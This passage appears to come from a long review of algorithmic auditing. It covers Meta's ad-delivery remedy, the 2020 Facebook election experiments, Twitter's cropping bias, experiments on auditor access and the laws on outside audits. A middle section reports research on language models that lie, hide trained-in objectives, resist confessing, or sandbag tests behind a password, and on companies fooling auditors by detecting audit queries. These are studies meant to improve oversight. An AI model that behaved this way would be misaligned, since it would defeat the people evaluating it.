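| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied. It had no records of individual users, so it could do little to check those totals. It also ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

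Guidehouse helped uncover faults that no outsider could have seen. It invented 10 million users and 10,000 ads for Meta to run through its calculations. While investigating the results, Meta discovered that its software sometimes sampled too few users when estimating who could have seen an ad. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left some ads out of the figures because they belonged to more than one category. Guidehouse concluded that Meta would have met the targets anyway.

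### Testing the remedy from outside

Meta applies the new system to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. Imana and colleagues therefore tested it by running pairs of identical ads, for things such as a hair product, golf and college courses, and labelling one ad in each pair as housing. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

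The researchers could not see Meta's figures for who was eligible to see each ad, so they estimated the right balance by averaging across the ads that the system had corrected. This assumes that the system works. The test is therefore better evidence that the system made different ads reach similar audiences than that Meta met the exact target.

The outside test thus broadly supported Guidehouse's finding, but it also measured effects on reach and price that Guidehouse could not. Ads under the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached. In four of the six tests with the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared, even as the gap between them shrank.

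The settlement counts views, not people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad the same weight, however many people see it. Using data on political ads, the researchers estimated that if Meta let the largest 19% of ads miss the 10% target for race, as the settlement allows, nearly 79% of all views would go uncorrected. They did not show that Meta does this, but they recommended that the reviewer check.

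They also tried splitting each ad budget equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Outsiders can rarely test a remedy without the company's help, but they could test this one because any advertiser can divide a budget. But most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

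The clearest disagreement with Meta concerns ads for jobs and credit. The settlement covers only housing ads, but ProPublica reported that Meta would use the system for job and credit ads too, and Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) described extending it to them later that year. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad with housing, job and credit labels, and with no label. Black users accounted for 43% to 44% of its views as a housing ad, 55% to 60% as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% with no label. The test used only one ad, run three times for each label, but it suggests that the voluntary version for job and credit ads, which the official reviewer does not check, does much less than the housing version.

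The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026 and does not require Meta to keep the system after that. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest revised in December 2024. The page was last updated in January 2025. It is unclear whether Meta still uses the system.

### The 2020 election experiments

For Facebook's news feed, the study done with the company's help came first. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, researchers at Meta approached two professors about studying the influence of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US election. The professors' team could then change what real users saw and ask them about their politics afterwards, which is impossible with test accounts.

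In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), the team gave a random sample of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first instead of one ranked by the algorithm. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the team expected this to reduce polarisation over political issues.

After three months with the chronological feed, users had not become significantly less divided on the issues or less hostile to the other party, and they knew no more about politics. But what they saw had changed a great deal. On both Facebook and Instagram, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

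The algorithm may still affect attitudes, even though the experiment found no effect. Three months is a short time to change political opinions, particularly during a presidential campaign. The participants had also used the algorithmic feed for years beforehand. Most of their friends were still using it, so the experiment could not show what would happen if the feed changed for everybody.

Another problem is that Meta temporarily altered the algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group's feed contained less misinformation than usual for part of the study. Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues, who had no part in the project, pointed this out in September 2024.

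Suppose that untrustworthy sources supply 4% of the posts in a chronological feed, 5% under the normal algorithm and 3% under the emergency version. A study run during the emergency would find that the chronological feed contains more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, although in normal times it contains less. This invented example shows how a sound experiment could mislead anyone who applied its results to another period. The criticism matters most for the finding about untrustworthy content. Nobody knows whether the normal algorithm would have affected polarisation differently.

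The original authors replied in a letter to *Science*, which had published the study. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions. Meta and its academic partners also said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The journal decided the paper needed no correction. That seems right, because the paper had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm as it ran at the time, but readers needed to know how unusual that algorithm was.

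The project had appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as its independent observer. According to Courthouse News, Wagner said Facebook had announced the algorithm changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

In a 2023 essay for *Science*, Wagner said he considered the studies trustworthy but called their independence "independence by permission". According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor the findings. But Wagner argued that outsiders do not know enough about a company's systems to ask about everything that matters, and the company has little incentive to tell them. They also have to trust its data, and Meta had given other researchers, through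 Social Science One, a dataset that left out about half of its US users.

### Twitter's photo previews

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when a tall picture contained a Black face and a White face, the preview often showed only the White one. Twitter's software chose which part to show by predicting where people would look first. Users made test pictures, including one with Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell in which the preview showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom.

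People tend to share the most striking examples, so these pictures could not show how often it happened. Vinay Prabhu, a machine learning researcher, tried 92 pairs of faces and found that the software picked the Black face 52 times and the White face 40 times, a difference small enough to be chance. Reliably detecting a preference of a few percentage points would take more than a thousand pairs.

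Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before release and found none. Three of its employees, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, then tested it again and published the results in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined photographs of celebrities in pairs and recorded which face the software chose. The software's choices departed from an even split by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of White people over Black people. The racial difference was 7% among women and 2% among men. These results confirmed the bias users had reported, but it was much weaker than their examples suggested.

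The employees could also explain part of it. The software scored every point in a picture and cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. If one face scored even slightly higher than another, the preview could leave out the second face.

Users had also complained that previews showed women's bodies instead of their faces. The employees found that the software missed the head in only about 3 of every 100 pictures, for men and women alike. When it did, it usually focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. But Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and John Whaley found in *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms* (2022) that it often cropped to women's bodies in full-length photographs taken in front of logos. Both findings can be correct, because the two teams used different kinds of pictures. The second finding would be more useful to a woman who posts photographs from events with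 sponsors' logos behind her.

In May 2021, Twitter began showing most photographs uncropped in its phone apps and published the code for the cropping software. That August it offered prizes to anyone who could find harms its own team had missed. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces, altered them gradually, and found that the software favored slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and favored text in the Latin alphabet over text in Arabic. The employees' study had compared people only by sex and race. Twitter disbanded the team that ran the competition in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

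### Who chose the questions

The outside and inside findings rarely conflicted on the facts. Most differences arose because the two sides asked different questions, and in each case the choice of question limited what the people with inside access could find.

Guidehouse had the narrowest task, which was to check whether Meta satisfied a measure that Meta and the government had negotiated. That check could not have revealed that the system made ads reach fewer people. The academics in the election project chose their own questions but still paid little attention to the changes in the algorithm. Twitter measured what its users had complained about, and the biases involving age, weight and language emerged only when it gave outsiders the software and let them decide what to look for. This suggests that an auditor's freedom to choose the questions can matter as much as the amount of access.

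Outsiders do not always ask better questions. Twitter's users could not have measured the bias from their own examples, and Ali and colleagues chose some jobs that were likely to produce extreme results. Outsiders can also depend on the company more than it seems. The advertising studies relied on the figures Facebook gives advertisers about who saw their ads, so errors in those figures would have made the studies' results wrong.

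Three cases are too few to support a general rule, especially when two involve the same company. The comparisons are also imperfect because the two sides differed in measures, material or timing as well as access. All three systems had attracted public criticism before the company gave outsiders access or published its own tests. Companies have less reason to do either when nobody is complaining, so systems with visible problems are probably overrepresented among those examined both ways.

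## Experiments that vary what the auditor can see

Audits of real systems differ in much more than access, so researchers use controlled experiments to measure how much a particular kind of access helps. They take a model whose faults they already know, vary a simulated auditor's access to it, and check how often the auditor gets the right answer.

### Records that are incomplete, noisy or invented

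Zaccour and colleagues used two public datasets to test how well an auditor can measure a racial gap from imperfect data. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and records who reoffended within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State and records who had public health insurance. For each dataset, they trained a model on 70% of the people to predict the outcome and kept the other 30% for the audit.

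With all the audit data, they calculated the gap many times on resampled data and noted the range that contained 95% of the estimates. This baseline interval served as the right answer. They then gave the auditor one of three kinds of access:

- totals only, meaning a table for each racial group of the model's correct and incorrect predictions;
- individual records, along with the model's predictions or the chance to obtain them by querying the model;
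- individual records without predictions, in which case the auditor trains a copy of the model.

The researchers also degraded the data in five ways: they shrank the sample, removed some of the model's inputs, deleted values for the disadvantaged group, added random noise to the totals, or replaced the real people with synthetic ones. The table shows how many estimates stayed inside the baseline interval for an auditor who had totals and for one who had records and predictions. The ranges cover both datasets, each in its original form and in a version they altered to create a large racial gap.

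| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the baseline interval |
|---|---|
| Totals with moderate noise, full sample | 100% |
| Totals with heavy noise, full sample | 63% to 99% |
| Records for 30% of the sample | 64% to 72% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49% to 95% |
| Records without the model's least important input | 12% to 93% |
| Synthetic records | 7% or less |

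This is a strict test, because an estimate can fall outside the interval and still point the right way.

Cutting the sample by 70% left an average of 68% of estimates inside the original interval. Sampling theory predicts a similar figure, about 72%. The spread of an estimate is proportional to 1/√*n*, so 30% of the sample gives 1.8 times the spread.

A wider spread does little harm when the gap is large, but it can reverse the finding when the gap is small. In the parole data, the true gap was −0.07, meaning the model put Black people at a seven-percentage-point disadvantage. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed White people at a disadvantage instead. The risk is probably lower for an auditor of a single deployed model, because these figures also include the variation from resampling each sample and retraining the model on 100 different splits of the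 data. By a rough calculation, chance alone would reverse the sign in only 1% to 2% of samples of 1,000.

The effect of a missing input depends on who runs the model. If the organisation deletes a column after making its predictions, the measured gap stays the same. If the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete file, the predictions change, and in the experiments this made large real gaps look smaller. An auditor who does not know the full list of inputs may never notice that one is missing.

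Synthetic data did worst. To make it, a program learns the statistical patterns in the real records and generates invented people who follow them. A racial gap is a link between two columns, race and prediction, and a generator can get each column right while weakening the link. Suppose a model flags 60% of Black people and 40% of White people, in groups of equal size. A generator that assigns race at random in half of its records will show 55% and 45%, which halves the gap even though the file contains the right number of Black people and the right number of flags. Generators also tend to leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities. Data from PrivBayes, one of the four generators tested, showed equal treatment whether the real gap was small or large. Zaccour and colleagues note that the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit both present synthetic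 data as a useful tool for audits.

Noisy totals are more reliable because the organisation calculates them from real people and adds the noise afterwards. The method tested, differential privacy, adds a random number to each count to hide whether any particular person is in the data. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where ε is a chosen setting, whatever the sample size. With ε at 0.5, a count typically moves by about 3. If the model flagged 250 of 500 Black people, that changes the rate by only 0.6 percentage points. With ε at 0.05, the count moves by about 28 and the rate by nearly 6 points, almost as much as the gap in the parole data. In a group of 5,000, the same noise would move the rate by only 0.6 points. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that totals were reliable at an ε of 0.05 for samples above 5,000, but samples of 1,000 needed an ε of about 0.5.

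A few noisy totals therefore give a better answer than thousands of synthetic records, although an organisation that hands over the records looks more open. But totals only cover questions that somebody asked before the organisation produced them, and they are little help in finding a cause.

Auditors who trained a copy of the model did about as well as those who had its predictions, when both audited the same number of people. But the auditors who trained a copy used 70% of their records to do it. In the parole case, they would have needed about 160% more data to get 90% of their estimates inside the baseline interval. They also had to know the type and settings of the organisation's model. The French non-profit La Quadrature du Net did something similar in 2023, when it reconstructed the family allowance fund's fraud model and tested it on simulated people.

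The researchers introduced each fault separately and expect that several together would make a dataset unusable. They also assumed that the recorded outcomes were correct, but the hospital and police records discussed in earlier sections were often wrong.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access to the model itself, number of queries and computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns the audit task from examples with known answers, and used bigger probes to represent more computing power. They trained probes 64 times for each combination of the three resources and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If many queries with little access work as well as a few queries with more access, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

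One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models that researchers had trained to have gaps of different sizes. Queries and computing power mattered most. Moving from the smallest probe to the largest cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the maximum gap is 1. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the whole model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the auditor can already see the outputs that determine the gap. The importance of computing power may partly reflect the experiment's design, since an auditor with plenty of queries could simply subtract one group's average from the other's.

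The results were very different when the developer cheated. In this task, the auditor asks about one person, and the dishonest developer returns the model's response for a different person, chosen because the model gives them the opposite prediction with similar confidence. An auditor that saw only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it made and however large its probe. Either prediction is plausible to an auditor that doesn't know the model's true response.

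Access to the model's internals helped the auditor. On average, seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC. Among the hidden layers, which are a neural network's intermediate stages of calculation, the one nearest the output added 0.06, the one nearest the input added 0.05, and the one between them added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the person the model actually processed, so the auditor can notice that they don't match the person in the query. This check would not catch a developer who built a second, better-behaved model and ran it on the right person, because the internals would then match.

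For the last task, the probe had to tell whether a language model was lying. The researchers used transcripts in which four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters assessed whether statements were true. Sometimes the models had instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The table gives the average AUROC.

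| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe did slightly better with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The benefit also depended on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, so an access rule that suits one model could be too strict or too lax for another.

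These scores were much lower on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, it was close to 0.50 for two of the models. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting these other lies, and more access also made them worse at detecting some. The probes may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who tested a probe only on the kind of lie it was trained on would greatly overestimate how well it detects others.

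### Searching for hidden behaviour

The probes were trained on examples with known answers, but an auditor of a chatbot often does not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Researchers simulate this situation with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret fault and another tries to find it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game in which the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the model's weights and training data was enough to uncover it, while the team limited to ordinary queries failed. This is limited evidence for deeper access, because it rests on one failure by one team. It also does not show whether the weights or the training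 data made the difference.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human auditors, which let the researchers repeat the game thousands of times. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

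With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The three best additions required no view of the model's internals:

| Technique, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

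One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent learned from this where to look. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points compared with chat alone, partly because they gave the agent false leads. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, often led it to report faults it did not have. With this tool, the success rate across all the models fell to 22.3%.

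Access to internals may still be useful despite these results. The agent ran on a fairly weak model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to use their tools more effectively. This agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Most members of the public could not use the successful techniques on a chatbot, because a company's website rarely lets customers remove the chat format or write the model's reply. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

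Another game dealt with sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. This would be dangerous if a developer relied on tests of harmful abilities to decide whether a model was safe to release. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

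The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones of sandbagging. The team that built the sandbagging models had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, so the models' mistakes looked natural. Probes of the models' activations correctly indicated deception in one model, but they also responded to the odd habits.

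The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored its full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors got two of the five right, fewer than expected from coin tosses. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers train models this way before testing them, to remove any sandbagging even if nobody can tell whether it was there.

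The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, too few to give reliable success rates. Models that respond to a password may also be easier to restore than models that sandbag without having been trained to. The same doubt applies to the other games, since researchers had implanted all the faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools on language models, says it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally.

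### How a company can pass an audit by recognising it

A company can cheat an auditor even if nothing is hidden in its model. It can change the model after the audit, or give the auditor different answers from those it gives everyone else.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied changes after the audit. They assume that the company must repeat the answers it gave, since the auditor could come back and ask the same questions. Let *S* be the set of questions, and let *μ* be the quantity the auditor measures, such as the gap in approval rates between men and women. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if it produces an estimate *μ̂* such that

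|*μ*(*h*) − *μ̂*| ≤ ε for every model *h* that the company could use and that gives the same answers on *S*

(This ε is a margin of error and is unrelated to the privacy setting.) The auditor's estimate remains roughly right whatever model the company switches to. The auditor has to know what type of model the company uses, as in the earlier example of the lender with a single income threshold.

Large models can fit far more patterns of answers than small ones. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions beats picking them at random. In that case, each answer gives the auditor no information about any other.

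Even random questions offer little protection against a lender that changes its decisions after the audit. Suppose a lender has 5,000 male and 5,000 female possible applicants. An auditor asks for its decisions on 500 of each and finds that it approves half of both groups. The lender can keep those 1,000 decisions, approve all the other men and reject all the other women. It would then approve 95% of men and 5% of women, but repeating the original questions would reveal nothing wrong. No real lender would want to do this, but a milder version could be profitable. The auditor's best defence is to come back later with new questions.

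New questions don't help if the company recognises that they come from an auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that receives all the audit questions at once, knows where they come from and can alter its answers. This is the worst case for an auditor, but it is plausible because, according to the paper, regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit.

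The auditor checks that the company's answers are fair and that they are plausible, meaning that an honest company could have given them. If the company knows which models are fair and which are plausible, it can pass both checks by answering with any model that is both. Such a model must exist, because if no plausible model were fair, the auditor would know the company was unfair without asking anything. An auditor therefore cannot catch this kind of cheating with a public test set or any other standard that the company knows.

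An auditor's private knowledge of the right answers can limit this manipulation. Suppose the lender's auditor has files on 100 men and 100 women and knows from another source who repaid their loans. The lender's real model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and is wrong about 30 of the 200 people, or 15%. To look fair by approving equal numbers of men and women, the lender has to change at least 20 answers. If those 20 answers were all correct, the error rate rises to 25%. An auditor who knows that good models for this task have an error rate of about 15% would be suspicious.

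But the lender would change the answers it was least sure of, and some of those were probably already wrong. If half of them were, the error rate would stay at 15% and the auditor would notice nothing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that if the right answers contain no gap between the groups, the auditor cannot catch a company that cheats optimally, because making the answers fair does not reduce accuracy in a way the auditor could detect.

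In experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could conceal a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the auditor asked more questions, up to 5,000, the unfairness that companies could hide fell to zero only in the easiest task, judging whether a celebrity was smiling. Nearly all good models classify smiles the same way, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors.

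The methods for faking fairness are also the ones honest developers use to make their models fairer, so a company that gave up some accuracy to treat people equally could look like it was cheating.

An auditor who has the company's records can still be misled. Le Merrer and Tredan describe a result by Fukuchi and colleagues on companies that publish a sample of their data as evidence of fairness. A company can select a sample that passes the test and that the auditor cannot distinguish from a representative one, even if the auditor knows how the full data are distributed. According to the theory, outside testers have one clear advantage, because a company that cannot tell test accounts from customers cannot change its behavior for the test accounts alone.

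### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try, so auditors test the ones they think of. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but they can't prove that a system has no failures. They also reveal little about what causes a failure or how to correct it. An auditor with the whole model can use its gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, look for particular concepts in its activations, and fine-tune it to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Auditors can also use documents and training data to decide what to test and to trace faults to the developer's choices.

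If a failure occurs on a fraction *q* of inputs, *m* random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. If a system fails on one input in 10,000, an auditor who runs 10,000 random tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that in such conditions even an auditor who adapts each question to earlier answers cannot avoid substantial errors, whereas one who examines the system's internals can. In practice, the auditor with internal access still has to find a signal that marks the dangerous behaviour, and the lie-detection results suggest that a signal found in one setting may fail in another.

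Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, disagreed with all five limitations that Casper and colleagues listed. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, she argued that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. In her view, if a system consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination, its reasoning does not matter. She also thinks that explanations of how algorithms work are nearly always nonsense, and that an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has an incentive to find fixable ones.

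Part of this dispute is over what counts as black-box access. O'Neil says that she uses all the historical data she can get to see how a system treated real people, and that companies supply the data or regulators insist on it. This is not black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because her auditor has the deployer's records, though they may never see the model. Her own example, the harm to Black patients from Optum's score, was discovered through such records.

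The experiments mostly support her on measuring differences in treatment. Goyal and colleagues found that opening the model barely improved estimates of a gap, and in the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, totals from real cases were enough. Her argument is weaker when the company is dishonest, because the data comes from the company. It also has little bearing on harms that have not happened yet, since historical records can't show what a model would do with a password that nobody has typed.

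Finding the cause may also be part of the auditor's job. The researchers who audited Optum's score knew that it predicted cost, so they could test a better target. An auditor who reports only that Black patients are worse off leaves the company to work out why, and the company may not want to.

Cen and Alur take a position between the two, regarding black-box access as the minimum for any audit but sometimes not enough. The same training data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so they argue that auditors need the finished model to see how the system in use behaves. Queries also expose few trade secrets, and the same test works on many systems. But auditors cannot learn from queries what the developer intended, which often matters in law.

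Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical test to decide how much more an auditor needs. The auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a hiring tool's pass rates for men and women must not differ by more than 10 percentage points, and an employer provides data on 100 of each. The tool passes 50 men and 42 women. The observed gap is 8 points, but with so few people the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 22. An auditor who presumes that the tool complies will pass the employer, because the data do not prove a violation, but one who presumes that it does not comply will fail the employer, because the data do not prove compliance either. An employer therefore gains by handing over as little data as possible under the first presumption, and by handing over more under the second.

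This is a useful way to think about small samples, which caused many of the errors in the simulations. But black-box results show how a system behaves in practice only if the company answers the auditor as it answers everyone else, so Cen and Alur's claim that they are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" is too strong. They mention manipulation as a problem for future work, and Cen later co-wrote the study by Goyal and colleagues in which auditors could not detect swapped answers from predictions alone.

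The games with language models only partly support Casper and colleagues. Only training the models reliably undid sandbagging, and an auditor limited to ordinary queries cannot train them. But the agent in *AuditBench* did best with black-box tools, and the human auditors of the sandbagging models got most of their answers wrong even though they could see the activations and train the models. More access lets an auditor do more, but so far it has not reliably led to the right verdict. When an auditor with full access reports finding nothing, the result is easier to judge if we know how often the same methods have found deliberately planted faults.

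## Laws that grant or deny access

Someone who tests a company's system without asking can break laws on computer crime, contract and copyright. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* argues that in the United States these laws discourage researchers from trying, particularly those who can't afford a court case. A few newer laws require companies to open their systems, but only to certain people and for certain purposes.

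### What an uninvited tester risks

The main US law on computer crime is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. It punishes people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the authorisation they have. Most websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts, and prosecutors have sometimes argued that anyone who breaks such terms exceeds their authorisation. On that reading, an auditor who uses fake accounts to test a site commits a federal crime.

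Christian Sandvig, who had helped to propose such audits in 2014, and several other researchers sued the government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who later worked on the pymetrics audit, wanted to put invented job seekers and employers on hiring websites to check for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. He then dismissed the case because the planned research was legal, which left nothing to decide. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling because it came from a trial judge.

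In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which binds lower courts, the Supreme Court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not people who misuse the parts that are open to them. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work, and the court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorisation. In a footnote, the court left open whether a contract can close off part of a computer or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

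After *Van Buren*, an auditor who scrapes public pages probably faces little legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The risk is greater for an auditor who opens new test accounts after the company has blocked the old ones, and perhaps also for one who continues after receiving a letter telling them to stop.

Neither ruling protects an auditor from a claim for breach of contract. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ Labs, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the computer-crime law. Later that year a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. A judge might have more sympathy for an academic than for a business that sold the results, but some companies now specify damages in their terms. Since November 2024, the terms of X (formerly Twitter) have set damages of $15,000 per million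 posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day.

Copyright law adds another risk, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for a similar exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Office advised against it, largely because it thought the companies' terms and account bans, not the Act, were blocking the research. It may well have been right, but the researchers still faced both the copyright risk and the companies' restrictions.

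### Projects that companies stopped

A company can end a research project without filing a lawsuit. Thousands of volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021, which also cut off their access to other Facebook data. The company said that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, left it no choice. The regulator replied publicly that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research, but it did not force Facebook to restore the accounts.

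About 1,500 volunteers for the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch used a browser add-on to record what Instagram showed them. AlgorithmWatch reported that pictures with bare skin were more likely to appear. In May 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and European data protection law. AlgorithmWatch closed the project that July, saying it could not risk a legal fight with such a large company. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

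Both projects relied on real people who had agreed to take part. Sandvig's 2014 paper had favoured human testers partly because computer-crime law seemed less likely to apply to them. But using volunteers doesn't stop a company from switching off the researchers' accounts, and volunteers' feeds contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Because of those posts, Facebook's privacy complaint had some substance, although it also served the company's interests.

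In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech. X complained of scraping, but it sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising lost when advertisers reacted to the reports. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the non-profit for its speech. X appealed.

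In August 2024, a Texas judge refused to dismiss X's other suit, against the media watchdog Media Matters. Media Matters had set up an account that followed only extremists and large brands, then refreshed the page until advertisements appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared there, but said that for several of the brands only Media Matters had seen them next to such posts, and that the test was therefore deceptive.

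X's criticism of the method was reasonable, because a test account shows what the system can do but not how often real users see it. Other researchers would normally respond by publishing a better estimate, but only X had the data to make one. If a company can sue over an unrepresentative test, the auditors most at risk are those without usage data, which includes most uninvited auditors.

### Evidence from uninvited audits in European courts

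Auditors are no safer in Europe. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) look mainly at French law and conclude that an auditor needs a right to audit, granted by a statute or by the platform. An auditor without that right risks prosecution whatever the audit finds.

Whether a court would accept an audit's results depends on the kind of audit. Suppose a travel website says that it lists flights from cheapest to most expensive. An auditor can disprove this by finding a single pair of flights in the wrong order. Audits like this suit a courtroom because the rule they test is precise. But if the test needs real people's data, such as CVs collected from the web, a judge may refuse to consider the results because the auditor had no right to use the data.

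Now suppose the website says only that it ranks flights by "relevance", and the auditor suspects it favours a business partner. The auditor has to send many invented searches, build a model that imitates the website's ranking, and study the model. This avoids the privacy problem. However, the evidence is then about the imitation and not the website, and Le Merrer and colleagues expect courts to give it little weight. They think such audits are more useful to whistleblowers. Several outside tests in earlier sections have the same difficulty, because they relied on a sample of a system's answers to infer how it worked.

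### Proposals for a safe harbour

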